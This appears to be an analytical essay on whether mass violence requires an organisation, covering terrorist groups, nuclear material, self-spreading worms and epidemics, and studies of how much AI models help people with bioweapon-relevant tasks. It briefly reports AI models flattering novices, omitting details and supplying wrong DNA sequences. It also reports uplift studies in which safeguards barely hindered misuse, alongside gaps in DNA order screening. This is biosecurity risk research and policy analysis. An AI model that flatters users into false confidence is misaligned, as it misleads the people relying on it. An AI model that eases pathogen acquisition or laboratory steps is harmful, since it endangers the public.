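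A lone worker also avoids some of the problems Ouagrham-Gormley describes. He has no colleagues who might withhold results and no manager who might punish him for a failed experiment, but he has nobody to learn from.

### When armed groups succeed at engineering

Aum may have been unusually incompetent. A project led by Gary Ackerman compared it with four other armed or criminal groups that attempted difficult engineering. The Provisional IRA built mortars, the Colombian rebel group FARC worked on submarines for smuggling drugs, Hamas dug tunnels into Israel, and the Mexican cartel Los Zetas built its own radio network. Ackerman (2016) concludes that at least some violent groups can achieve "genuinely impressive feats of engineering" while the authorities are hunting them, but that success is far from guaranteed.

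Unlike a hidden cell, most of these groups controlled territory or had a sympathetic population around them, and they could try again after a failure. The IRA spent about two decades improving its mortars. It is also easy to tell whether a mortar or a tunnel works, whereas Aum released useless liquids for years before it changed course. The successes are therefore better evidence about what established groups can do with familiar technology than about biological weapons. They do count against the idea that only governments can manage complex engineering.

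Skills can also spread between groups when people move. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that people linked to cartels joined the country's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, although the attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared. Kempkey and colleagues say that groups have so far passed on human skill rather than knowledge from AI. A skill that people once had to learn in war can evidently become common within a few years, at least when the equipment is cheap and mistakes are survivable.

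### Nuclear weapons

The claim that mass violence needs an organisation is strongest for nuclear weapons, for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons training to design a bomb from public sources. They took less than three years, and the laboratory judged the design credible. MacKenzie and Spinardi would stress that a design is not a weapon. But if a few clever people could get that far sixty years ago, intelligence was probably never the scarcest of the things needed to build a bomb.

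The scarcest input for a nuclear weapon is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Aum bought land in Australia, intending to look for uranium there, but got little further. Al-Qaeda took advice from two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists. Neither group is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb.

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, judged in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) that terrorists could not realistically carry out a nuclear attack without a state's complicity or failure. A government would have to give them a weapon or the material to make one, or lose control of either.

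Failure is the more likely of the two, and it does happen. After the Soviet Union collapsed, guards went unpaid and police in several countries seized small amounts of stolen material. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a review of writing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, found that nearly all writers on the subject thought instability in the former Soviet republics could play a key role. So an attacker may not need a state's help if he can find a state that guards its material carelessly. But he would still need people to steal the material, move it and build something with it, and AI advice about physics would not get him past guards.

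Individuals or private groups could much more plausibly acquire radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, than nuclear weapons, because hospitals and factories use radioactive material. Most experts expect radiological weapons to cause panic and expensive contamination rather than thousands of deaths.

### Are the biological barriers falling?

The nuclear argument doesn't apply to biology, because living things reproduce and an attacker does not need an industrial plant to make the material. A contagious pathogen would also spread by itself. The cases above don't establish what is possible now, because Aum's programme ended in 1995 and the Soviet one collapsed a few years earlier, before cheap gene sequencing, mail-order DNA and most modern laboratory kits.

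Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that about 30,000 people could already follow the basic protocols for assembling a virus from DNA. He expected that within a decade, tens of thousands of people would be able to get the information they needed to start a pandemic by themselves. If he is right, the claim that mass violence needs an organisation is already close to false for biology, and it still holds mainly because nobody has given these people the instructions.

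Esvelt's figure of 30,000 is a rough estimate, and it measures a fairly narrow ability. Following a protocol in a well-equipped laboratory with colleagues nearby is easier than doing it in secret. Ouagrham-Gormley would add that published protocols leave out a lot, and that new techniques require new tacit skills while making old ones unnecessary. But most of the 30,000 presumably do have a laboratory and colleagues, since that is how they learned. They are potential insiders, and the case of Ivins suggests that colleagues may not notice a threat in time. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, 3,000 people is still far more than the number of governments.

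The price of made-to-order DNA has also fallen, from several dollars a letter around 2000 to about ten cents or less now. Commercial laboratories will carry out many routine experiments for a fee, so a customer can have skilled work done without learning the skill or recruiting the laboratory's staff into a plot.

In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt reported a test of how well DNA companies screen their orders. They placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, with 38 companies, and 36 filled them. The pieces were harmless as delivered, and turning them into a virus would still have taken considerable skill. The buyers were also experts on how screening works, so the test measured screening against sophisticated customers. The result was still bad, because those customers are the most likely to be able to use what they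 buy.

### The rules on ordering DNA

Many large DNA companies check customers' identities and screen orders against lists of dangerous sequences, a practice they began voluntarily. In April 2024, the White House science office published a framework that would require anyone spending federal research money to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed in August without a replacement. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for compulsory screening at institutions with federal funding, and for a way for companies to share information about suspicious customers.

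Neither the framework nor the plan would bind a company that sells only to private customers. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require sellers themselves to screen. The European Commission had proposed its own rules in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law, and Britain has published voluntary guidance for companies.

Screening matters to the argument because it gives someone outside the plot a chance to object. A company that checks the order and the customer is closer to a recruit who calls the police, while one that fills every order is no more of an obstacle than a shop that sells machetes. Screening cannot stop a scientist who already has the pathogen in his freezer.

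## Weapons whose effect does not depend on the number of attackers

The harm that scientist could do depends heavily on which pathogen is in the freezer. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the outbreak caused by the 2001 letters ended after 22 infections. A contagious virus could have kept spreading without further work by the sender.

With machetes or rifles, the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of attackers, as long as they can reach their victims. With a bomb or a nerve agent, it depends on the device and on how many people are nearby. A thirteenth man aboard the *Enola Gay* would not have increased the death toll, and a second explosion would have required a second bomb. With a self-spreading weapon, most of the harm comes from copies that the attackers did not make.

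These differences do not match the usual categories of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthrax and botulinum toxin are biological, but the amount released limits how many people they can harm, as it does with sarin. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, notes that neither the anthrax letters nor Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack used a contagious agent. We can therefore learn little about self-spreading weapons from the best-known chemical and biological attacks.

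The claim that mass violence needs an organisation is strongest for hand-held weapons, because someone has to hold the victims or keep finding them. For a device, the strength of the claim depends on how hard the device is to get, so it holds much better for nuclear bombs than for airliners. The claim is weakest for self-spreading weapons. Attackers might still need an organisation to make one, but their number hardly matters once it is released.

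### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe how a disease spreads with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each case infects. Suppose a release infects 100 people directly. They infect 100 × R others, who infect 100 × R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total is:

100 + 100R + 100R² + … = 100 / (1 − R)

At R = 0.5, the 100 initial cases lead to 200 cases in total. At R = 0.9 they lead to 1,000, and at R = 0.99 they lead to 10,000. The attackers' effort still matters in this range, because doubling the initial cases doubles the total.

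Above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the outbreak grows until it runs short of people to infect or people change their behaviour. In the simplest textbook model, everyone mixes with everyone else and nobody reacts to the disease. The share of the population that eventually catches it, z, then satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

This gives about 58 per cent at R = 1.5 and 80 per cent at R = 2. The equation leaves out the number of initial cases because a number that is small compared with the population makes almost no difference. An attacker who infected 1,000 people instead of 10 would start the epidemic sooner but make it hardly any larger.

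Real epidemics are usually smaller than this model predicts. R depends on the germ, but also on how many people are immune and how much contact people have. If frightened people stay at home and health officials trace contacts, R might fall from 1.5 to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. An outbreak can also die out by chance early on, even when R is above 1, because many infected people infect nobody else. The number of deaths also depends on the share of infected people who die, which is small for most contagious diseases.

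A self-spreading weapon could kill no one or millions, and the attacker would have little control over which. The size of the attacker's organisation would be a poor predictor of the death toll.

### One student's program

Software provides the best-documented example of one person's work multiplying beyond his control. In autumn 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how poor network security was. He meant the program to spread widely without interfering with normal use of the computers.

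Several copies on one computer would slow it down and draw attention, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway after every seventh yes. He expected shutdowns, which typically happened every week or two, to remove the extra copies.

Morris's mistake was much like misjudging a reproduction number. Once most of the vulnerable computers had a copy, nearly every check would find one. In a simplified model, a copy that made c checks before the next shutdown would produce c/7 new copies, so the extra copies would multiply if c were above seven and die out if it were below. Morris underestimated the number of checks, and the worm overwhelmed computers that he had meant it to leave alone.

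Robert Morris released the worm on November 2 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to hide where it came from. When he saw how fast it was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it. The worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late.

*Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, says that the Morris worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. The internet then had just over 60,000 computers. University experts did most of the work of removing the worm, which took most sites two days. The court put the cost at $200 to more than $53,000 per site, and Morris received probation, community service and a fine of $10,050.

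Morris caused harm on a national scale with about a month's work, alone. He was a skilled programmer, so his case does not show that a novice could have done the same. He also relied on a network that other people had built, although its operators had no more chance to object than the Germanwings co-pilot's airline did. The damage was limited partly because he did not want to cause any. GAO found that a few changes to the program could have made it far more destructive.

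### What a state added

American prosecutors allege that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in June 2017, was the work of a government. The Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced the indictment of six members of one unit of Russian military intelligence and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. No court has tested these allegations. Three of the victims lost nearly $1 billion between them, and the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* puts the alleged total at $10 billion.

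The Russian state could provide salaries, colleagues and protection from arrest, but it didn't need people to spread the program from one company to the next, because the program spread by itself. Four programmers is very few for $10 billion of damage, although the indictment may not name everyone who worked on the program.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two cases came from having a state behind the attack, because Morris meant no harm and the internet of 2017 had vastly more computers, including some that ran factories, ports and hospitals. NotPetya also broke into Windows computers using a method that the US National Security Agency had apparently developed and that hackers had published online that spring. So a large organisation had done some of the hardest work without agreeing to the attack, and anyone else with enough skill could have used the same code.

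### Why so few people died

Neither program is known to have killed anyone. NotPetya came closer, because for about a week it cut off a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals from its most important computer systems, including those for surgery and radiology.

WannaCry, another self-spreading program, infected 34 English hospital trusts in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared activity at infected and uninfected trusts. Admissions fell by about 6 per cent at the infected trusts, which cancelled around 13,500 outpatient appointments, and five of them had to divert ambulances. But the study found no difference in deaths in emergency departments.

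They call mortality a crude measure of harm, and their method could have missed a small effect. The average trust had only about one emergency department death every three days. The margin of error would allow for roughly 20 additional deaths across the infected trusts that week, and the study did not count patients who died on a ward or after a delayed cancer appointment. The study is good evidence that there were not hundreds of extra deaths in emergency departments, but it does not rule out a few.

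A later study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. If 100 is the national average, as is usual for such indices, that would mean about 7 per cent more deaths over the year. For a one-week disruption to cause this by itself, deaths that week would have had to rise to more than four times the normal level. It is more likely that the affected hospitals differed from the others in some other way.

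Software spreads through machines, and a broken machine kills someone only if people can't do its work another way in time. When WannaCry disabled hospital computers, doctors went back to paper, and patients went to hospitals whose computers still worked. People can also repair machines, and copies of a program tend to share the same weaknesses, so one countermeasure can work against many copies. On the day WannaCry appeared, a researcher halted its spread everywhere by activating a switch in its code.

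Some of these protections would weaken in a larger attack. If every hospital in a region lost its computers at once, patients would have nowhere else to go, and Ghafur and colleagues say nobody knows what would happen then. So far, though, the attacks have shown only that one person can make something that spreads very widely, not that he can kill thousands with it.

In a closer parallel from biology, one man with no organisation started an epidemic that killed millions of rabbits. In 1952, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, infected two rabbits on his walled estate with myxomatosis, a viral disease, to get rid of the rabbits there. The disease escaped, and within about two years it had killed most of the wild rabbits in France. Like Morris, he had not intended this. The parallel is limited because he didn't have to create the virus, French rabbits had no immunity to it,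 and rabbits can't stay at home or develop a vaccine as people can.

### Joy's argument

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) argued that new technologies would give individuals this kind of power over people. He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to be large. He thought that anyone with the right knowledge could use genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (machines built from individual molecules) without large facilities or rare materials. Their products might also be able to copy themselves, he wrote, so one robot could become many, whereas a bomb "is blown up only once".

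Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, had a personal reason to think about lone attackers, because one of Ted Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured his friend and fellow computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy remarks that "we're lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist".

Someone as intelligent, patient and secretive as Kaczynski might have been far more dangerous with training in molecular biology. But a molecular biologist needs a laboratory, so Kaczynski would probably have had to keep his university job, where colleagues might have noticed something.

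Joy's forecast has held up unevenly. Nobody has built the self-copying robots and molecular machines he feared, but genetics has moved in the direction he expected, with cheaper DNA and laboratories for hire. The weakest part is his claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough, at least if it means knowledge that someone can read. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons count against that reading. The claim is more plausible if "knowledge" includes practical skill like Bruce Ivins's, but far fewer people have that skill.

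### If nuclear bombs had been easy

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had not required rare materials and anyone could have made one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. His scenario begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine".

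Bostrom, a philosopher, argues that Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, and any of them might have told someone else. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, unemployed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. Scientists abroad would have discovered it too. Confiscating every battery and piece of glass would have been nearly impossible. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, he expects that people would have destroyed many cities and that governments would have resorted to constant surveillance and executions.

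In this story, the danger comes from the large number of people who could each destroy one city, since a few of them would want to. No individual destroys civilisation, because making hundreds of bombs and taking them to hundreds of cities would still be very hard for one person.

Bostrom also compares two less extreme cases. In one, five people with moderate skills can build a small nuclear bomb in a year. He thinks most cities would probably survive, although a group like Aum would be much more dangerous. In the other, the same five people can make a biological agent in a year, and releasing it in one place is enough to kill billions. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The outcomes differ, even though the team's size and skill are the same, because the disease spreads beyond where it is released while the bomb's damage is limited.

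These cases illustrate what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

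The easy bomb shows that nuclear weapons are hard to build because of physics, and that nothing about human societies guaranteed this. It is not evidence that any such weapon is possible. People in the imagined world are just as likely as we are to refuse to help a murderer, but the murderer doesn't need their help. Kevin Kelly's rule that more powerful technology takes more people to operate would be false there. Rutherford's mistake is also a reason not to rely too heavily on an expert's assurance that something is impossible.

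### Can one person test such a weapon?

In The Technium, Kelly gives practical reasons to doubt that a rogue scientist could make a lethal infection. The scientist would have to keep testing it to be sure it worked, which is hard to do alone, and avoid killing himself or the people he loves. Kelly concludes that the work would take money and many smart people.

Testing is a serious obstacle, especially for a new pathogen. A programmer can test a worm on his own machines, but nobody can secretly measure how a new disease spreads through a city. Laboratory results may be misleading, because a germ that grows well in a dish may infect people poorly or not at all. An attacker who skips the tests will therefore probably fail.

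But this objection may not hold in every case, and it is weaker for a disease that has already spread among people. Its past spread partly serves as a test, although many people may now be immune. Morris's case shows that too little testing can also make an attack worse than its author intended. The need to protect oneself would deter many attackers, but not those who expect to die.

The need for many specialists is an equally uncertain barrier, because it tends to shrink as a technology matures. Kelly himself writes that a lone genius can't make complex technology without society's help, "at least in the beginning". Reading the first human genome took large teams, but a small laboratory can now read one routinely. It still relies on specialists, but they have built their skill into machines and kits and don't know who will use them. Some steps are much harder to simplify this way than others,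 so we can't assume that making a weapon will become easy just because reading DNA did.

Kelly can also cite the fact that no lone actor is known to have caused an epidemic among people. Amodei explains the lack of contagious attacks by arguing that even skilled attackers such as Ivins and Aum could not make or obtain a suitable agent. That may be true, but there have been too few attempts to tell whether the task is impossible or just very hard.

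### A claim about technology

The claim that mass violence needs an organisation therefore depends on which weapons exist and how hard they are to obtain. It is close to true for rifles and machetes, and it is true for nuclear bombs as long as the materials stay scarce and guarded. For a contagious pathogen, it is true only if making or obtaining one takes an organisation. That could change if equipment became cheaper or a skill spread, even if people remained just as willing to report a plot or refuse to join it.

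This does not mean that an individual can cause mass violence this way today. Armand-Delille had an existing virus and a population with no immunity, and Morris had a network whose owners had hardly thought about security. A person who wanted to start an epidemic would have to obtain a dangerous pathogen, keep it alive and infect people with it without being caught. The pathogen would then have to spread despite existing immunity and the response of doctors and governments. Failure at any of these steps could end the attempt, and the mathematics of R covers only the spread.

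A country can also protect itself substantially without stopping every attacker. If early detection, vaccines and cleaner indoor air keep R at 0.5, a release that infects 100 people leads to about 200 cases in total, however skilled the attacker.

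## How much AI adds to an attacker's knowledge and skill

An attacker who wants to start an epidemic can fail at any of several steps. If he has to succeed at all of them, his overall chance is the product of his chances at each one:

success rate = knowledge × materials × laboratory work × release

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained person has a 10 per cent chance of learning what he needs to know, a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials, a 10 per cent chance of doing the laboratory work and a 30 per cent chance of releasing the result effectively. The table shows what happens if AI improves his knowledge, and if it also triples his chance of doing the laboratory work.

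| What AI improves | Knowledge | Materials | Laboratory work | Release | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.06% |
| Knowledge | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.54% |
| Knowledge and laboratory work | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.62% |

Better knowledge makes this person nine times as likely to succeed, but he still fails more than 99 per cent of the time. The danger also depends on how many people try. If 100 people like him each made one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would rise from 6 per cent to 42 per cent.

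After that, more knowledge adds almost nothing to his overall chance of success. Even perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.6 per cent, because raising one step's probability to 1 multiplies the total by only 1 divided by that step's current probability. Any further increase has to come from the other three steps, so it matters a great deal whether AI helps with laboratory work.

By the same arithmetic, AI adds more risk when it helps a trained insider than when it helps a novice. Suppose the insider has a 50 per cent chance of having all the knowledge he needs, 90 per cent for materials, 80 per cent for laboratory work and 30 per cent for release, or 10.8 per cent overall. If AI raises his knowledge to 90 per cent, his overall chance becomes 19.4 per cent. His chance less than doubles, but it rises by 8.6 percentage points, compared with about half a point for the novice, so helping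 one such insider adds as much risk as helping 18 novices.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is the chance of passing that step for someone who has passed the earlier ones. Someone careful enough to find good instructions is probably also more careful than average in a laboratory. The formula also assumes a single try at each step. If an attacker can repeat the laboratory work ten times, with an independent 10 per cent chance each time, his chance of succeeding at least once is 65 per cent. Repeated attempts could therefore help him more than AI does, as long as nobody notices what he is doing.

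### Many weak attackers or a few powerful ones

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a chain like this to ask whether amateurs or powerful actors such as governments are the greater biological threat. The chain begins with a harmful intention. As *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises it, the actor then needs an idea, and must turn the idea into genetic data, turn the data into something alive, and grow, test and release it.

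They assume that the steps are independent, and that an actor's chance of passing each one rises with his power along an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors nearly always fail a step, very strong ones nearly always pass, and the chance changes quickly in between. They also assume that power follows a power law, so weak actors are far more common than strong ones. In simplified form, the number of successes to expect from actors with power x is proportional to:

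x^(−α) × S(x)^N

The first term is how common such actors are, S(x) is their chance of passing one step, and N is the number of steps. Weak actors are more common, but powerful actors are more likely to pass each step, and that advantage matters more as the number of steps grows.

For example, suppose that 10,000 weak actors and 10 powerful actors all attempt an attack. Each weak actor has a 20 per cent chance of passing any given step, and each powerful actor has a 90 per cent chance. These numbers are also invented.

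| Steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |

When an attack requires six steps, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors outnumber powerful ones a thousand to one, but when it requires only four, the likely culprit is a weak actor. *Who Should We Fear More* also finds, in its general model, that a powerful actor is the likelier culprit when many steps are necessary, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls.

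This is a serious problem for the claim that mass violence needs an organisation, because the historical pattern could change abruptly. States could account for nearly all biological weapons for decades and then stop being the main danger after a fairly small change in technology.

AI is more likely to make steps easier than to remove them, but easing several steps can have a similar effect to removing one. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins and has a freely downloadable version, could make four of the seven steps in their version of the chain easier. They say that these judgements are subjective. In the six-step example above, raising a weak actor's chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent at four steps would increase the expected successes by weak actors about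 fivefold, which is almost exactly the effect of removing one step altogether.

But Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly determines who succeeds. If only one weak actor in a thousand can pass one step, 10,000 of them will achieve at most ten successes on average, even if AI makes every other step trivial.

### Whether one step is much harder than the rest

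In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) estimates that finding out whether a new agent will spread is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as difficult as the earlier steps. He also describes Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that amateurs are most of the danger, but in their model this is true only when the chain of steps is short.

His reason is that how well a germ spreads depends mostly on the people it infects and how they behave, and only slightly on the germ itself. In his view, neither a designer nor an AI system can work it out from the genes, because they don't contain enough information. Someone has to collect the missing information by testing, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. An attacker who chooses an agent that spreads poorly has to distribute more of it himself, which again requires people and equipment.

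If Montague is right, AI could make every other step easy without giving individuals the ability to create a new pandemic. Even if the true multiplier were a tenth of his figure, nearly everyone who tried would still fail. But his argument covers only new agents capable of global catastrophe, and an attacker who wants to kill thousands doesn't need a new disease, or even a contagious one.

Like Kelly's objection about testing, this one is weaker for diseases that have already spread among people. Montague replies that defenders know more about such diseases. If smallpox returned, health officials would have vaccines and would recognise the emergency at once. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it doesn't make the disease harder to produce.

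### What AI does for novices at a computer

Early tests measured planning on paper. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, small teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. Two teams had chatbots but little knowledge of them or of biology, and their plans ranked worst and third-worst of the 15. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it tested models from 2023.

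*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices, using mid-2025 models from several companies. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and most did one long computing task with or without AI. The study used eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

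After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, so there was less for AI to find.

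Experts without AI had attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, the novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without, while the experts scored 22 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which makes their lower scores less surprising.

The novices often did worse than the AI models alone, because they had to decide which answers to trust and weren't very good at it. When people using AI said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time. An attacker with the same overconfidence can't look up the correct answer afterwards. He may find out he was wrong only when an experiment fails, and even then he may not know which of his beliefs caused the failure.

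Nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely mitigate misuse. That may be too strong, since the participants were answering test questions rather than asking for help with a murder, but the result is little evidence that the safeguards worked.

### What AI does for novices in a laboratory

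Zhang and colleagues left open whether the gains would carry over to laboratory work. The best evidence is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

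Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the novices worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, and together they represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody taught the novices how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

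Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people less likely to succeed. The confidence interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

The other results were a little more favourable to AI. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The gap was largest for growing cells, where 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, against 55 per cent of those without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but among people who attended nearly every session the rates were 80 and 62 per cent, and the difference was significant. Those with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the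 later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but doesn't rule out a small disadvantage, and it is unlikely that these models more than tripled the chance of success.

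For the three core tasks together, the pooled estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. In the invented chain at the start, knowledge alone raised the attacker's chance to 0.54 per cent. If AI also improved his laboratory work by a factor of 1.32, his chance would be 0.71 per cent. With a factor of 2.35, the top of the interval, it would be 1.27 per cent. These models seem to have provided less than the threefold improvement in the table.

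Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This may be because much of the skill is knowing what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean, which is easier to show in a video than to describe in writing. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less than they had believed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

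The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a detected effect is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't double those odds.

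### Why the two studies can both be right

If the two studies measured different steps in the process, AI could greatly improve test scores while hardly changing how many people finish a laboratory project.

But AI's help did not divide neatly between knowledge and manual skill. In the laboratory, it seemed to help most with growing cells, the more hands-on task, and least with assembling DNA. This was partly because the models often gave novices incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These were mistakes about information, which a newer model might not make. Growing cells also proved easier than the researchers had expected, since more than half of the people without AI managed it with no teacher. This is slight evidence that tacit knowledge, which Danzig thought Aum Shinrikyo lacked, is a higher barrier in some parts of biology than in others.

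The difficulty of judging advice may explain more. A novice may lack an expert's ability to ask a precise question and recognise a bad answer, and so follow a wrong instruction as readily as a right one. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40 per cent of those with access to AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. Later novices may be better at using it.

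Several things missing from both studies would tend to make AI look less dangerous than it is:

- The models were from mid-2025. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes evidence that AI agents can now operate specialised biology software, which once took expertise of its own.
- Real attackers could work for much longer. The laboratory sessions came to 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the rules forbade studying in between. Aum spent years on its weapons.
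- Real attackers might care much more about succeeding. The people in the trial received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing the protocol.

Other omissions, by contrast, made the novices' task easier than an attacker's. The novices had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a lone attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. They did not have to combine the separate tasks into a single project or release anything. They also did not have to work in secret, which would prevent an attacker from asking a colleague to look at his cells. The trial therefore came closer to measuring the laboratory step alone than the whole process, and even in that step the novices had advantages that many attackers would lack.

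### What AI does for people with training

Nearly all of this evidence concerns novices, who may be the wrong people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about skilled actors than about novices. According to the article, AI models in tests by Google and Anthropic generally helped experts do research faster but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement.

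This fits the example of the insider, whose absolute gain was much larger than the novice's. But there are far more novices, and the number of people who want to attack matters as well as the number who could. A graduate student in virology has most of what a novice lacks, and the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet attacks by such people are extremely rare. Good laboratory trials of skilled people would be more informative than another test of written answers, but they are harder to arrange because experts are few and expensive.

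### From a trial to a death toll

Even a perfect trial would not show how many people AI might kill. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to bridge this gap for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people at each level of training
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory
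- the chance that someone would still catch or stop them
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

He then imagines an AI system that enables another 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. He estimates that this would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death figures are averages over many possible years with no such epidemic and a few in which millions die.

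In his model, the number of people able to engineer a virus without anyone stopping them grows elevenfold, but the annual chance of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold. This is because he thinks the people AI makes capable would be less likely to try than trained biologists are.

His estimate of the chance with AI is very uncertain. Its 90 per cent range runs from 0.15 to about 13 per cent a year, and the lower end is no higher than his central estimate without AI. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Their agreement gives slight support to his reasoning, but they had read his report first and relied on the same scarce evidence.

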